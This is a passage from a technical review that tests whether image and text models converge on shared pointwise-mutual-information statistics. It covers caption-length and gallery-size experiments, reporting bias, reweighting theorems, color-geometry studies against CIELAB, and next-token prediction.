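The ordering is as predicted, but most of the good-view encoder's error lies above its bound. Some of the excess may come from DINOv2, which learned from crops and may itself encode a lot of nuisance. Li notes that a low bound doesn't guarantee agreement. In one of Li's constructions, two encoders with three coordinates had scene-explained fractions of 1, so the bound was zero, but their error was 4.58 out of 6.

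For the PMI argument, these measurements mainly test the independence condition. Captions by different people have roughly independent wording, and the encoder trained on such pairs did retain less of what was specific to each caption. In theory its fraction should be 1, but it was 0.804. Lost detail probably explains part of the shortfall. If one caption mentions a dog and another omits it, their embeddings should differ, but the measurement counts that difference as nuisance. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real modalities are lossy and that their theorems assume otherwise.

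### Shared information and longer captions

Huh and colleagues expect shared information and model capacity to cap alignment when observations are lossy. They don't derive a formula for the cap, and mutual information alone can't determine how similar two kernels are. Each of the two blurry cameras shares 1.04 of a possible 1.39 nats with captions that identify every event. But one camera changes no entry of the PMI table by more than 0.27, while the other changes one entry by 1.32. An accurate cap would have to depend on which events the observations confuse.

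Huh and colleagues tested the role of information by varying the length of captions. They took images with long, detailed descriptions and used a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to summarize each description in a given number of words while keeping as much salient visual information as possible. The alignment between vision models and language models, averaged over the models, was higher for longer captions.

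This fits the proposed cap, but it isn't a direct test of the PMI argument, which requires the observations a learner trains on to be lossless. The language models here had already finished training, so changing the captions could not change their learned kernel, only the inputs used to evaluate it. Longer captions also differ from shorter ones in more than the amount of information they contain. For example, a language model's embedding of a caption is an average over its tokens, and an average over more tokens may be less sensitive to individual words.

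Koepke and colleagues extended the test to descriptions of about 500 words, written by a Gemini model. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures the distance between every pair of items in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two models' distances. On the Wikipedia benchmark, longer descriptions raised the correlation between vision and language models from 0.48 to 0.64, but the gains stopped at around 250 words. Language models that read the same descriptions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with each other.

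Alignment plateaus as captions grow longer. We would expect it to keep rising if short captions were the only obstacle, so the plateau suggests that the models have also learned different kernels. We can't tell why from the plateau, because the models differ in their training text and images, training pairs and losses. Even a 500-word description also omits much of what a photograph shows.

The disagreement is mostly in the weaker patterns. On images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, Koepke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest patterns in each model, but 0.55 when they kept all the patterns. Models of the same modality agreed on the weaker patterns, so these aren't just noise. The PMI argument predicts agreement on the whole table, so agreement on a few leading patterns only partly supports it.

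### Averaging several captions

Several captions of one scene can help to separate accidental differences in wording from real disagreement between models. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats a caption's embedding as the scene's average embedding plus a deviation specific to that caption. The measure of alignment is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole similarity tables on a scale from 0 to 1. If the deviations in the two modalities are uncorrelated, the observed score is a product:

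observed CKA = CKA of the scene averages × image reliability × text reliability

Each reliability is between 0 and 1 and rises toward 1 as we average more observations. Two captions per scene are enough to estimate how much averaging more would help, so we can check the model's predictions. On 5,000 video clips, predictions from two captions differed from the observed scores for 6, 12 and 18 captions by at most 0.004 on average.

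The correction can reverse comparisons between models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned better with DINOv2 than every language model with 7 billion parameters did. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia language models on the video clips. Its apparent lead on those clips came largely from giving similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene.

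Low scores from single captions are therefore weak evidence against a shared kernel, but averaging captions can't restore detail that every caption omits. Kutlu points out that the corrected score measures agreement with the average human caption, not with the scene. In the four-event world, averaging would remove differences in how people describe the white patch, but it would not separate the gull from the snow.

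### Many captions and many images

In real collections of captioned images, the mapping between images and captions is far from bijective. In the Wikipedia data behind the standard benchmark, Koepke and colleagues found that 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image and 24.6% of images have more than one caption.

They tested the effect with a dataset that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each photograph. They kept the queries fixed and gradually added the extra images or captions to the gallery, the collection they searched for neighbors. With ten neighbors, the mutual nearest-neighbor score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

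Koepke and colleagues trace this result to the score, although it looks like strong evidence against convergence. When a prompt has 12 images, the nearest neighbors of one image are mostly the other 11. A text model has only one copy of the prompt, so the prompt's neighbors have to be other prompts. The two sets of neighbors barely overlap, even if the models agree on how the prompts relate. CKA and RSA, which compare all pairs of items, stayed nearly constant on the same embeddings as images were added. CKA, for example, remained between 0.63 and 0.66.

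Ideal PMI learners would do even worse on this test. Suppose each prompt is an event whose highest PMI is with itself, and the images add only independent nuisance. The image learner and the text learner then have the same kernel over events, by the cancellation result. But all ten nearest neighbors of each image would come from its own prompt, so the score would be zero. The drop is therefore not evidence either way about whether the models have learned PMI.

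### Galleries of millions

Gallery growth through new scenes rather than extra copies needs a different explanation. For one pair of image and text models, the ten-neighbor score fell sharply as the gallery grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the single-neighbor score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Koepke and colleagues checked whether any two models could pass such a test. As the gallery grew to a million items, two language models from the same family continued to agree on the nearest neighbor about 60% of the time, and two DINOv2 models agreed 35% to 45% of the time. So large galleries don't make agreement impossible. Replacing the original captions with 500-word descriptions raised the image–text scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

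Lost detail would produce this pattern. Suppose the query is a photograph of a car. In a small gallery, the nearest neighbor in both modalities may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbor can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make. If captions rarely mention pose, a text learner has to treat cars in different poses as one event. Both kernels can then rate cars as similar to each other but differ on which car is nearest.

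The drop is therefore evidence against the original PMI argument, in which both modalities share one kernel in full detail, but it is compatible with a version in which each modality has the PMI kernel of the events it can distinguish. It can't show that either model has learned PMI, because most language models train by predicting the next word and DINOv2 is not a standard contrastive learner.

Larger galleries also weaken the evidence that scale leads to a shared kernel. When alignment was measured using ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 items, stronger language models aligned better with DINOv2. That trend disappeared among a million items, but returned when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the gallery as neighbors. They also tested 36 newer language models on the original 1,024 items. Models that scored higher on four tests of reasoning and knowledge did not show the higher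 alignment expected from the trend among older models, though the trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction. The improvement with scale that Huh and colleagues observed is therefore greater agreement about broad categories, which two models can share without having the same PMI table.

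## Whether images and text share one set of co-occurrence statistics

Huh and colleagues tacitly assume that images and text record the same events in the same proportions. Bijective observations don't guarantee this, because they only preserve the probabilities of recorded events. For example, a camera fixed on a ski slope films every skier, while people may write about skiers mainly when they fall.

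### What people leave out of text

People rarely state the obvious, a tendency known as reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites a finding that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that how often an event is described does not reliably predict how often it happens. It adds that this affects people too, since blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals are consistent with how poorly the language of sighted people conveys those colors.

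Captions have the same problem. Kamath and colleagues searched several caption collections for keywords and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a very large web collection, describe a spatial relation such as "left of", even though any photograph of two objects shows one. In COCO, where annotators wrote the captions, the figure is 3.7%. When people described the same COCO photographs using instructions from two newer datasets, they mentioned counts and spatial relations two to three times as often, so the statistics of the text changed while the images did not. More data would not fix this, because people's habits don't change with the size of the dataset.

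A caption that omits "left of" mostly just loses detail, as in the previous section. Bananas show more clearly how text can distort frequencies. Most ripe bananas are yellow, but Kamath and colleagues report that "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared human judgments of objects' colors with the colors given in text. By all but one measure, text matched the judgments worst for objects with a single typical color, where the color is least worth mentioning.

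Direct evidence about co-occurrence also comes from *You shall know an object by the company it keeps*, in which Sadeghi and colleagues derived representations of objects from the scenes they appear in. According to Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*, these representations agreed only partly with those derived from text. The scenes linked fruit to other fruit and to kitchen items, while text largely missed the link to kitchen items. Bonner and Epstein also applied a version of word2vec to the object labels of 22,210 scenes. The resulting vectors grouped objects by setting, such as kitchen or street, whereas ordinary word2vec vectors also grouped them by type, such as vehicles or seats.

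Since both models use essentially the same algorithm, the difference probably comes mostly from the data. But it could reflect the co-occurrence window as well as the choice of events. Two objects co-occur in the scene model if they are anywhere in the same picture, while two words must be close together in a text.

### When unequal sampling leaves PMI alone

PMI already corrects for how common each thing is, so some differences in sampling might not matter. Gupta and colleagues work out when this is true for models trained on image–caption pairs. They treat each dataset as a selection from one underlying distribution p*, in which image x has a weight u(x) and caption y has a weight v(y):

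p(x, y) = u(x) v(y) p*(x, y) / Z

Z is the average of u(x)v(y) over the underlying pairs, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weights can represent filters for image quality or caption language.

To find the new PMI, we need the new frequency of each image. Summing over captions gives

p(x) = u(x) p*(x) E[v | x] / Z

where E[v | x] is the average weight of the captions that accompany image x. The frequency of a caption has the same form, with E[u | y] as the average weight of its images. When we divide p(x, y) by p(x) p(y), the weights u(x) and v(y) cancel, but the averages don't:

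PMI(x, y) = PMI*(x, y) + log Z − log E[v | x] − log E[u | y]

Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that E[v | x] is the same for every image and E[u | y] is the same for every caption. The extra terms are then constant and add up to zero, because Z is the product of the two averages. Models trained on two such datasets therefore have the same optimal scores, apart from any constant that comes from the loss.

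Keeping only English captions would satisfy the condition if every image were equally likely to have one. Removing violent captions would violate it, because those captions mostly accompany violent images.

We can see the condition fail in the four-event world by treating one member of each pair as an image and the other as a caption. Suppose that the dataset gives A and B, the beach events, half weight on both sides. Beach images have beach captions 84% of the time, so the average weight of their captions is 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.58. For ski images it is 0.92, and Z is 0.605. The PMI of A with itself then rises by log(0.605/0.58²) = 0.587, while that of C with itself falls by 0.336:

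| Pair | Original PMI | PMI with beach events at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0.732 | 1.319 |
| A with B | 0.247 | 0.834 |
| C with C | 0.732 | 0.397 |
| C with D | 0.247 | −0.089 |
| A with C | −1.139 | −1.014 |

The wave and the gull now have a much higher PMI than the snow and the skier, although the underlying world has not changed.

### Distances survive better than inner products

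For learners with a single encoder, this kind of selection does less harm than the table suggests. If the inner products equal PMI plus a constant, the squared distance between the embeddings of a and b is

PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, a) P(b, b) / P(a, b)² ]

The frequencies of the individual events cancel in the squared distance between two events. If the dataset gives each event a weight and multiplies the probability of every pair by the weights of its two members, those weights cancel too. In the table above, weighting leaves the squared distance from A to B at 0.97 and from A to C at 3.74.

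So an image learner and a text learner could see events in quite different proportions and still end up with the same embeddings, apart from a rotation and a shift. Huh and colleagues' argument therefore tolerates some reporting bias, provided we compare distances and not inner products or angles. This tolerance also requires embeddings of unrestricted length, which many contrastive systems don't have.

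The cancellation fails when what people leave out depends on what else is present. Suppose writers find a gull by the sea or a skier in the snow too obvious to mention, so half of the partner pairs never reach the text. The PMI of partners then falls from 0.247 to −0.272, and the squared distance between them rises from 0.97 to 2.36. No choice of weights for individual events can produce this change. Bananas seem to be an example, since people omit "yellow" for bananas but presumably not for cars. The evidence on reporting bias is therefore a problem for the shared-statistics premise, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the bias depends on the pair.

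Filters can also depend on the image–caption pair. LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B, was filtered with CLIP, based on how well each image matched its caption. Separate weights for images and captions can't describe such a filter. One of the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments was trained on LAION-400M.

### One rotation for images and captions

Those experiments compare CLIP with three other image–text models: a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, SigLIP, and FLAVA. For each comparison, Gupta and colleagues embedded the same photographs with both models, subtracted each model's average embedding, and found the rotation or reflection that best mapped one set of embeddings onto the other.

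On photographs of pets, the rotation raised the average cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of an image from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. Once the text averages were subtracted, the same rotation also aligned the two models' text embeddings, almost as well as a rotation fitted to text. About 10 to 15 categories of pet were enough to find a good rotation, and the rotation also worked on a different collection of images.

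This is surprising because CLIP-like models place images and captions in largely separate regions of the embedding space, so a map fitted to one region need not work in the other. When Gupta and colleagues allowed any linear map, or a small neural network, the fit improved for images but worsened for text.

A second theorem explains the shared rotation. Suppose two models of the same dimension give the same scores to enough pairs of images and captions. The second model's image embeddings must then be Af(x), where f(x) is the first model's embedding and A is some matrix. To keep the scores the same, the text embeddings must change by the inverse transpose of A. Word2vec has the same ambiguity between word and context vectors. But these models scale all embeddings to length 1, so A has to preserve the length of every image embedding. If the images are varied enough, A must be a rotation or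 reflection. The inverse transpose of such a matrix is the matrix itself, so A also maps the first model's text embeddings to the second's.

The result is good evidence that contrastive training on different web collections leads to similar image–text scores. It doesn't show whether images and text have the same co-occurrence statistics, because every model in the comparison learned from images and captions together. Theorem 5.1 concerns how often an image accompanies a caption, whereas the argument of Huh and colleagues concerns how often images occur near other images and texts near other texts. Two datasets could have the same image–caption frequencies but different image–image and text–text frequencies.

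Gupta and colleagues also say that versions of CLIP preserve image–text similarities much better than similarities within one modality. This is hard to reconcile with their main result, since a rotation would also preserve inner products between images. The discrepancy may come from their formula for the within-modality case, which multiplies one model's embedding of an image by the other model's embedding of another image. Such products are arbitrary until we align the two spaces.

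### How much a mismatch in pairs can matter

Balestriero and LeCun give a bound for separately trained encoders whose pairs follow different distributions. It applies to whitened JEPAs with k coordinates, which learn the k leading patterns of a co-occurrence table. Let K₁ and K₂ be the two modalities' tables, with entries P(a, b)/√(P(a) P(b)). Theorem 2 states that, after the best rotation,

distance ≤ (2√2/δ) × min( √k ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂ , ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F )

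The distance is the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings of an event. The first norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the tables, and the second is the square root of the sum of that difference's squared entries. δ is the spectral gap of K₂.

Suppose an image learner's pairs follow the four-event table, but a fraction w of the text learner's pairs come from a world where the wave's partner is the snow and the gull's partner is the skier. With one coordinate, the gap is 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48 and the first norm is 0.48w, so the bound is 2.83w. The actual distance is zero as long as w is below 0.5, because the text learner's best coordinate still separates the beach from the ski slope. Above 0.5, it separates the wave and the snow from the gull and the skier, and the distance jumps to its maximum of 1.41, which the bound reaches at exactly w = 0.5.

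A PMI learner would respond at a much smaller w. At w = 0.1, the PMI of the wave and the gull has already fallen from 0.247 to 0.169, and that of the wave and the snow has risen from −1.139 to −0.877.

Balestriero and LeCun checked the bound on 300 random worlds with between 8 and 39 events. In each, they mixed the world's co-occurrence table with an unrelated one to represent the second modality. The error never exceeded 18% of the bound. This confirms the theorem but also shows that the bound is loose, so a high bound doesn't mean that two encoders will disagree.

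The theorem also assumes that each event has the same frequency in both modalities, which Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge as a limitation. Reporting bias violates this assumption. If text gives the beach events half weight, as before, a text JEPA with one coordinate places them at 1.78 and the ski events at −0.56. The image JEPA places them at 1 and −1, and no rotation can match the two. The selection therefore affects a JEPA's embeddings, even though it left distances between PMI embeddings unchanged.

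To test the effect of mismatched pairs on real data, Balestriero and LeCun used MSR-VTT, a collection of short video clips with 20 captions each. They trained one image encoder on pairs of different frames from a clip and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. They then compared both with a text encoder trained on different captions of each clip, and with DINOv2, which itself learned from crops. The mutual nearest-neighbor scores on 1,000 test clips were as follows:

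| Training pairs of the image encoder | Score with the text encoder | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different frames of one clip | 0.067 | 0.132 |
| Crops of one frame | 0.059 | 0.144 |

Each difference had the same sign in all three training runs. If the crop-trained encoder were simply better, it should also have agreed more with the text encoder, but it agreed less. This suggests that encoders agree more when their training pairs relate inputs in similar ways, which is how Balestriero and LeCun interpret the result.

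The theorem doesn't strictly predict this, because it only limits how large a disagreement can be. DINOv2 also isn't a whitened JEPA, and it learned from different images. With the text encoder, the advantage of frames over crops is small, and it reversed when Balestriero and LeCun measured how often a clip's caption was among the five nearest (9.9% for frames, 10.5% for crops). DINOv2's closer match to the crop-trained encoder is more robust, since it also appeared in retrieval, where the correct image came first 28.5% of the time for crops and 21.9% for frames.

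## Color geometry recovered from text and from pixels

When an image model and a text model agree, we don't know whether the structure they share matches anything outside them. Color is one of the few subjects where we can check, because psychologists have measured how similar people find different colors. Huh and colleagues chose color for their one test of the PMI argument on real data.

### CIELAB as an outside standard

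A screen specifies a color by its red, green and blue intensities (RGB). Distances between these triples are a poor guide to how different two colors look. CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976, instead uses lightness (L*), a green-to-red axis (a*) and a blue-to-yellow axis (b*). Its designers chose the scales so that equal distances would correspond to roughly equal perceived differences, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

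RGB and CIELAB are related, but they space colors differently. Full-strength red, green and blue are equally far apart in RGB. In CIELAB, red is 171 units from green and 176 from blue, while green and blue are 259 apart.

CIELAB is only approximately uniform. For colors that are far apart, direct human judgments of similarity are a better standard, but few early studies of language models used them.

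### Color words in early language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They started from a study in which 51 Americans named each of 330 color chips. They kept the 18 most common color words and gave each word the average position, in CIELAB color space, of the chips people had given that name.

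To get each model's vectors, they put each word into simple sentences about objects that come in many colors, such as skirts and fans. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), with Kendall's rank correlation, to compare the similarities between the vectors with those between the colors in CIELAB. They also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB and measured how much more of the variation it explained than it did with the colors shuffled.

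| Source of the vectors | Rank correlation with CIELAB | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| BERT, average layer | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| ELECTRA, average layer | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| fastText, a relative of word2vec | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI, window of three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| PMI, window of one word | 0.14 | 0.72 |

A rank correlation of 0.24 means that if we pick two pairs of colors at random, the pair that is more similar in BERT is also more similar in CIELAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

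Abdou and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence statistics contain part of this structure and that large language models encode it markedly better. The second claim seems too strong. BERT's 0.24 is the best result from many layers, and its average layer scored below fastText and barely above PMI. With only 18 words, differences of this size could easily be noise.

The PMI result does not directly support the PMI kernel, because it concerns a different quantity. Abdou and colleagues used each color word's whole row of PMI values as its vector, whereas in a PMI kernel the similarity of "red" and "orange" is their PMI with each other. The two measures can differ a lot. For example, "black" and "white" probably have a high PMI because of the phrase "black and white", although no two colors are further apart in lightness.

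Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013), in *Distributional Learning of Appearance*, proposed that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts, which makes those contexts a plausible source of color structure. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found that word embeddings also link colors to other properties, such as red to hot and blue to cold. Many people blind from birth make very similar associations, which they probably learned from language.

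Abdou and colleagues found that cool colors, such as blue and green, matched CIELAB less well than warm ones, such as red and yellow. They suggest this is because warm colors more often belong to objects that people talk about, while cool colors more often belong to backgrounds. Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", also aligned worse, since the color there is mostly metaphorical. Color words that often modify nouns aligned better, but frequent use in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference.

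Larger models aligned better, with scores from 0.08 for the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 for the largest. Huh and colleagues cite this trend as a sign that models approach human perception as they get better at modeling co-occurrence in text.

### Later and larger language models

Studies of newer models disagree about how much human color structure the models contain, largely because the studies measure different things. The most impressive result comes from *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's similarity ratings for every pair of 93 colors with ratings from 426 people with typical color vision.

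They compared the two tables in two ways. First, they computed a rank correlation. Then they removed the color labels from both tables and searched for the matching of colors between them that best preserved the similarities. If the tables have the same detailed structure, this search should match each color with itself.

| Compared with human judgments | Rank correlation | Colors matched without labels |
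|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distance | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

GPT-4 and CIELAB have similar correlations with human judgments, but only GPT-4 passes the harder test. So a fairly high correlation can reflect broad agreement, such as reds being closer to oranges than to blues, even when the details differ. The table also shows that CIELAB distances imperfectly match how people judge large color differences.

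However, GPT-4's success doesn't show that it learned color from the co-occurrence of color words. Kawakita and colleagues gave the models each color as a hex code, which states the RGB intensities directly (#9B081A means red 155, green 8 and blue 26, each out of 255). GPT-4 must have done more than compare these numbers, because plain RGB distance matched only 5.4% of colors. But it could have drawn on anything it had read about color, including lists that pair codes with names. Its ratings are also answers to questions, which may not reflect the inner products of its embeddings.

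In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) again used hex codes to examine the embeddings of four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The hues formed a ring much like the human color wheel, and language models form circular arrangements for other cyclic concepts too. The match with human judgments peaked in the early-middle layers and weakened in later ones.

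Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used ordinary descriptions instead, such as "dark green" and "dull teal". They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), where 1 is perfect agreement, to compare CIELAB with the representations of five text-only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. On samples of 122 English descriptions, each model's best layer scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and its last layer between 0.08 and 0.17.

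In three of the five models, the best layer was layer 0, which only looks up a fixed vector for each token, before the network has combined any words. Part of the agreement may therefore come from shared words. "Dark green" and "light green" share a token, and people use "green" for colors that look alike, so a model that registered only shared words would still agree somewhat with CIELAB. This would also help explain why descriptions with a basic color word scored 0.31 to 0.41 at their best layer, while those without one scored 0.07 to 0.10. The random and shuffled baselines of Loyola and colleagues don't test this explanation.

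Loyola and colleagues also compared descriptions of the same colors in different languages. Agreement between languages, which was 0.60 to 0.71 in layer 0 of the text-only models, was much higher than agreement with CIELAB. They conclude that language models share a geometry that reflects how people name colors and is only weakly grounded in perception, which they present as a challenge to the Platonic hypothesis.

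*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found a similar result in a translation model, after averaging the model's representations of 11 basic color words over 135 languages. The strongest pattern followed the order in which languages are thought to acquire color words, and the second strongest separated warm hues from cool ones. If text statistics have a strong pattern that pixels lack, ideal learners trained on each would not reach the same kernel.

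### Two maps of color

Huh and colleagues made one map of color from pixels and two from text, and compared each with CIELAB.

For the pixel map, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They drew 300,000 pairs of pixels that lay within 4 pixels of each other and rounded each pixel's color to a grid in RGB space. Counting how often each pair of grid colors occurred gave a co-occurrence table, from which they computed PMI. They then defined the dissimilarity of two colors as

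c − PMI(a, b)

where c is the largest PMI in the table, which keeps every value at or above zero.

For the text maps, they used the same color-naming study as Abdou and colleagues, but their filter left 20 words instead of 18. They put each word into three sentences. For red, these would be "The color red", "This color is red" and "The color of this thing is red". They avoided naming objects, since an object may suggest a color of its own.

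Two language models turned the sentences into vectors: RoBERTa, which learned by predicting hidden words, and SimCSE, a contrastive model built on RoBERTa. The dissimilarity of two color words was the Euclidean distance between their average vectors.

The remaining steps were the same for all three maps. Huh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to place the colors in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. They ran it 1,000 times and kept the best fit. They then rotated, shifted, rescaled and, if necessary, mirrored the result to match CIELAB as closely as possible.

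The last step can adjust only seven numbers and one reflection, while a map of 20 colors has 60 coordinates, so it has little freedom to force a match. It also changes only what the PMI argument does not determine. The linear maps used by Abdou and colleagues can stretch some directions more than others. Huh and colleagues avoided such stretching because it distorts distances and easily overfits 20 points.

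All three maps look roughly like CIELAB, with light colors at one end, dark ones at the other and similar hues together. Huh and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence in images and in text recovers roughly the same perceptual representation. They judged the resemblance by eye and gave no score for it.

### What the maps leave untested

The color study doesn't directly test whether contrastive networks learn the PMI of their data, or whether images and text have the same PMI.

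Huh and colleagues computed PMI for the pixel map from counts, without using a network, so the map shows a possible target for a contrastive learner rather than a learned representation. The map also differs from the ideal learner's embedding, in which PMI determines squared distances. In the four-event world, the snow is 3.9 times as far from the wave as the gull is when dissimilarity is measured by c − PMI, but only 2.0 times as far in the ideal embedding.

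The text half, by contrast, uses trained networks but never computes the PMI of color words. RoBERTa is trained to predict hidden words rather than contrastively, and whether that leads to PMI is a separate question. SimCSE is contrastive, but the unsupervised version used here forms each positive pair by encoding one sentence twice with different random noise. As we saw, the PMI table for such same-event pairs doesn't show which events occur together. SimCSE's color structure probably comes from RoBERTa's earlier training or from the network's built-in biases.

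There is also no bijection between the two sets of events, words and pixel colors, because "green" covers many grid colors and people often give one color several names. The co-occurrence windows differ too. Two pixels co-occur if they are at most 4 pixels apart, which usually puts them on the same surface, whereas two color words in a text may describe different objects or no object at all. Under these conditions, even ideal learners would probably reach different PMI kernels, so if the maps agree, something other than a shared PMI table may be responsible.

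Trained image models provide some of the missing evidence from pixels. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, showed the 330 chips to eleven vision models, as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They measured how well each model matched 86 overlapping human color categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people, after removing what CIELAB distance alone could explain.

On the spheres, two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, scored about 0.46. No other model exceeded 0.28, and the contrastive image–text models ranged from −0.03 to 0.28. The models differ in their data as well as their objectives. The contrastive ones also learned from captions, so their target was not the PMI of neighboring pixels. Still, these scores are not evidence that contrastive training is especially good at recovering human color structure.

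Image–text models also make large errors on individual objects. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), models chose a color from a grid for a given word. Their choices matched people's for "banana" and "pumpkin", but they chose the same blue square for several unrelated words, including "apple".

### Smooth surfaces as an explanation

Neighboring pixels usually lie on the same surface and have nearly the same color. To check whether this alone would produce a map like CIELAB, we can imagine images that contain only smooth variation.

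Take brightness first. Let a and b be the brightness of two neighboring pixels, measured from the average in standard deviations. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

PMI(a, b) = −½ log(1 − ρ²) + [2ρab − ρ²(a² + b²)] / [2(1 − ρ²)]

The squared distance between the ideal embeddings is PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b), which simplifies to

ρ(a − b)² / (1 − ρ²)

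The embedding therefore reproduces the brightness scale exactly, up to a constant factor. If ρ = 0.9, two brightness levels that differ by one standard deviation are √4.74 = 2.18 apart in the embedding. The learner recovers the scale only because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values.

The same calculation works for three color channels if neighboring pixels are equally correlated in every direction of RGB space. The result is a copy of RGB rescaled in each direction relative to how much colors vary in that direction. In photographs, the three channels usually rise and fall together, so colors vary most from dark to light. The rescaling would shrink that direction and enlarge differences between hues, giving a lightness axis with the hues arranged around it, broadly as in CIELAB.

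Rounding the colors to a grid doesn't prevent this. Huh and colleagues say the rounding keeps RGB distances from biasing the result, and their calculation does treat each grid color as a mere label. But if neighboring pixels have close RGB values, the counts will show which labels stand for close colors.

Real images contain more than smooth variation. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten (2026) simulated the eye's responses to 503 calibrated photographs. The colors were far from normally distributed, with extreme values concentrated in a few directions that Belsten links to the hues people see as pure red, green, blue and yellow. However, this finding concerns how often individual colors occur, and PMI divides by those frequencies, so the finding doesn't show whether the pairs in CIFAR-10 contain anything beyond smoothness.

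The color study has no baseline for judging how much the pixel map reflects human color perception. The simplest baseline would be RGB distance, which Kawakita and colleagues found to have a correlation of 0.60 with human judgments. If the pixel map had a correlation of 0.90 with RGB distance, it could have a correlation of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 with human judgments without containing any information about how people see color beyond what RGB distance provides.

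A learner that picks up the smoothness of surfaces has learned something true about the world, but text contains no surfaces. If pixels yield a CIELAB-like map because surfaces are smooth, and text yields one because people describe colors by how they look, the two maps agree for different reasons. Human vision could be the common cause, since it shapes how people talk about color and engineers designed the RGB channels around it. Color would then be a poor test of whether two modalities share the co-occurrence statistics of one world.

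### A decisive version of the test

A better experiment would use the same events in both modalities. The naming data let us do this by assigning each pixel to the word that people most often use for its color. With 20 words, images and text would each give a 20 × 20 table of PMI, with 190 pairs of different colors. The co-occurrence windows should also match, for example by counting two colors as co-occurring if they appear in the same photograph or the same caption.

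We could then compare the image table with the text table directly, before training any network. The PMI argument requires them to be equal apart from a constant. If "black" and "white" have a high PMI in captions but a low one in photographs, the premise of shared statistics fails for that pair, even if both maps closely resemble CIELAB.

The next step would be to train one contrastive encoder from scratch on each set of pairs. Each encoder's inner products should match the PMI table of its own data in value as well as order.

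Human similarity judgments would be a better standard than CIELAB for the comparison with people. The image encoder should match these judgments better than both RGB distance and an encoder trained on artificial images with the same smoothness but no objects. Igali and Shamoi's partial correlation could remove the effect of RGB distance, just as it removed the effect of CIELAB. Matching the colors without labels would show whether the agreement extends to individual colors.

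Finally, we could change the co-occurrence statistics and test whether the encoder's inner products change to match. Suppose we recolor the training photographs so that orange appears with blue twice as often, without changing how common each color is overall. The PMI of orange and blue then rises by log 2 = 0.69 nats. At a temperature of 1, their inner product should rise by the same amount relative to pairs whose PMI hasn't changed, even though this makes the encoder's color similarities less like those people perceive.

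## Whether next-token and masked-word training lead to PMI

The PMI result is about contrastive learners, but most of the language models that researchers compare with vision models learned by predicting words. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen predict the next token (a word or part of a word), while BERT and RoBERTa predict tokens hidden in a text. In both kinds of training, the best score a model can give a token includes the PMI between that token and its context. Neither kind requires the representations of two contexts, or of two tokens, to have an inner product equal to their PMI.

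### The best score for next-token prediction

A next-token model turns the text so far, called the context c, into a vector h(c). It also has an output vector w_v for each token v in its vocabulary. The probability it gives to v as the next token is

p(v | c) = e^(h(c) · w_v) / [sum of e^(h(c) · w_u) over all tokens u]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. With unlimited data and enough dimensions, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Taking logarithms gives

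h(c) · w_v = log P(v | c) + b(c)

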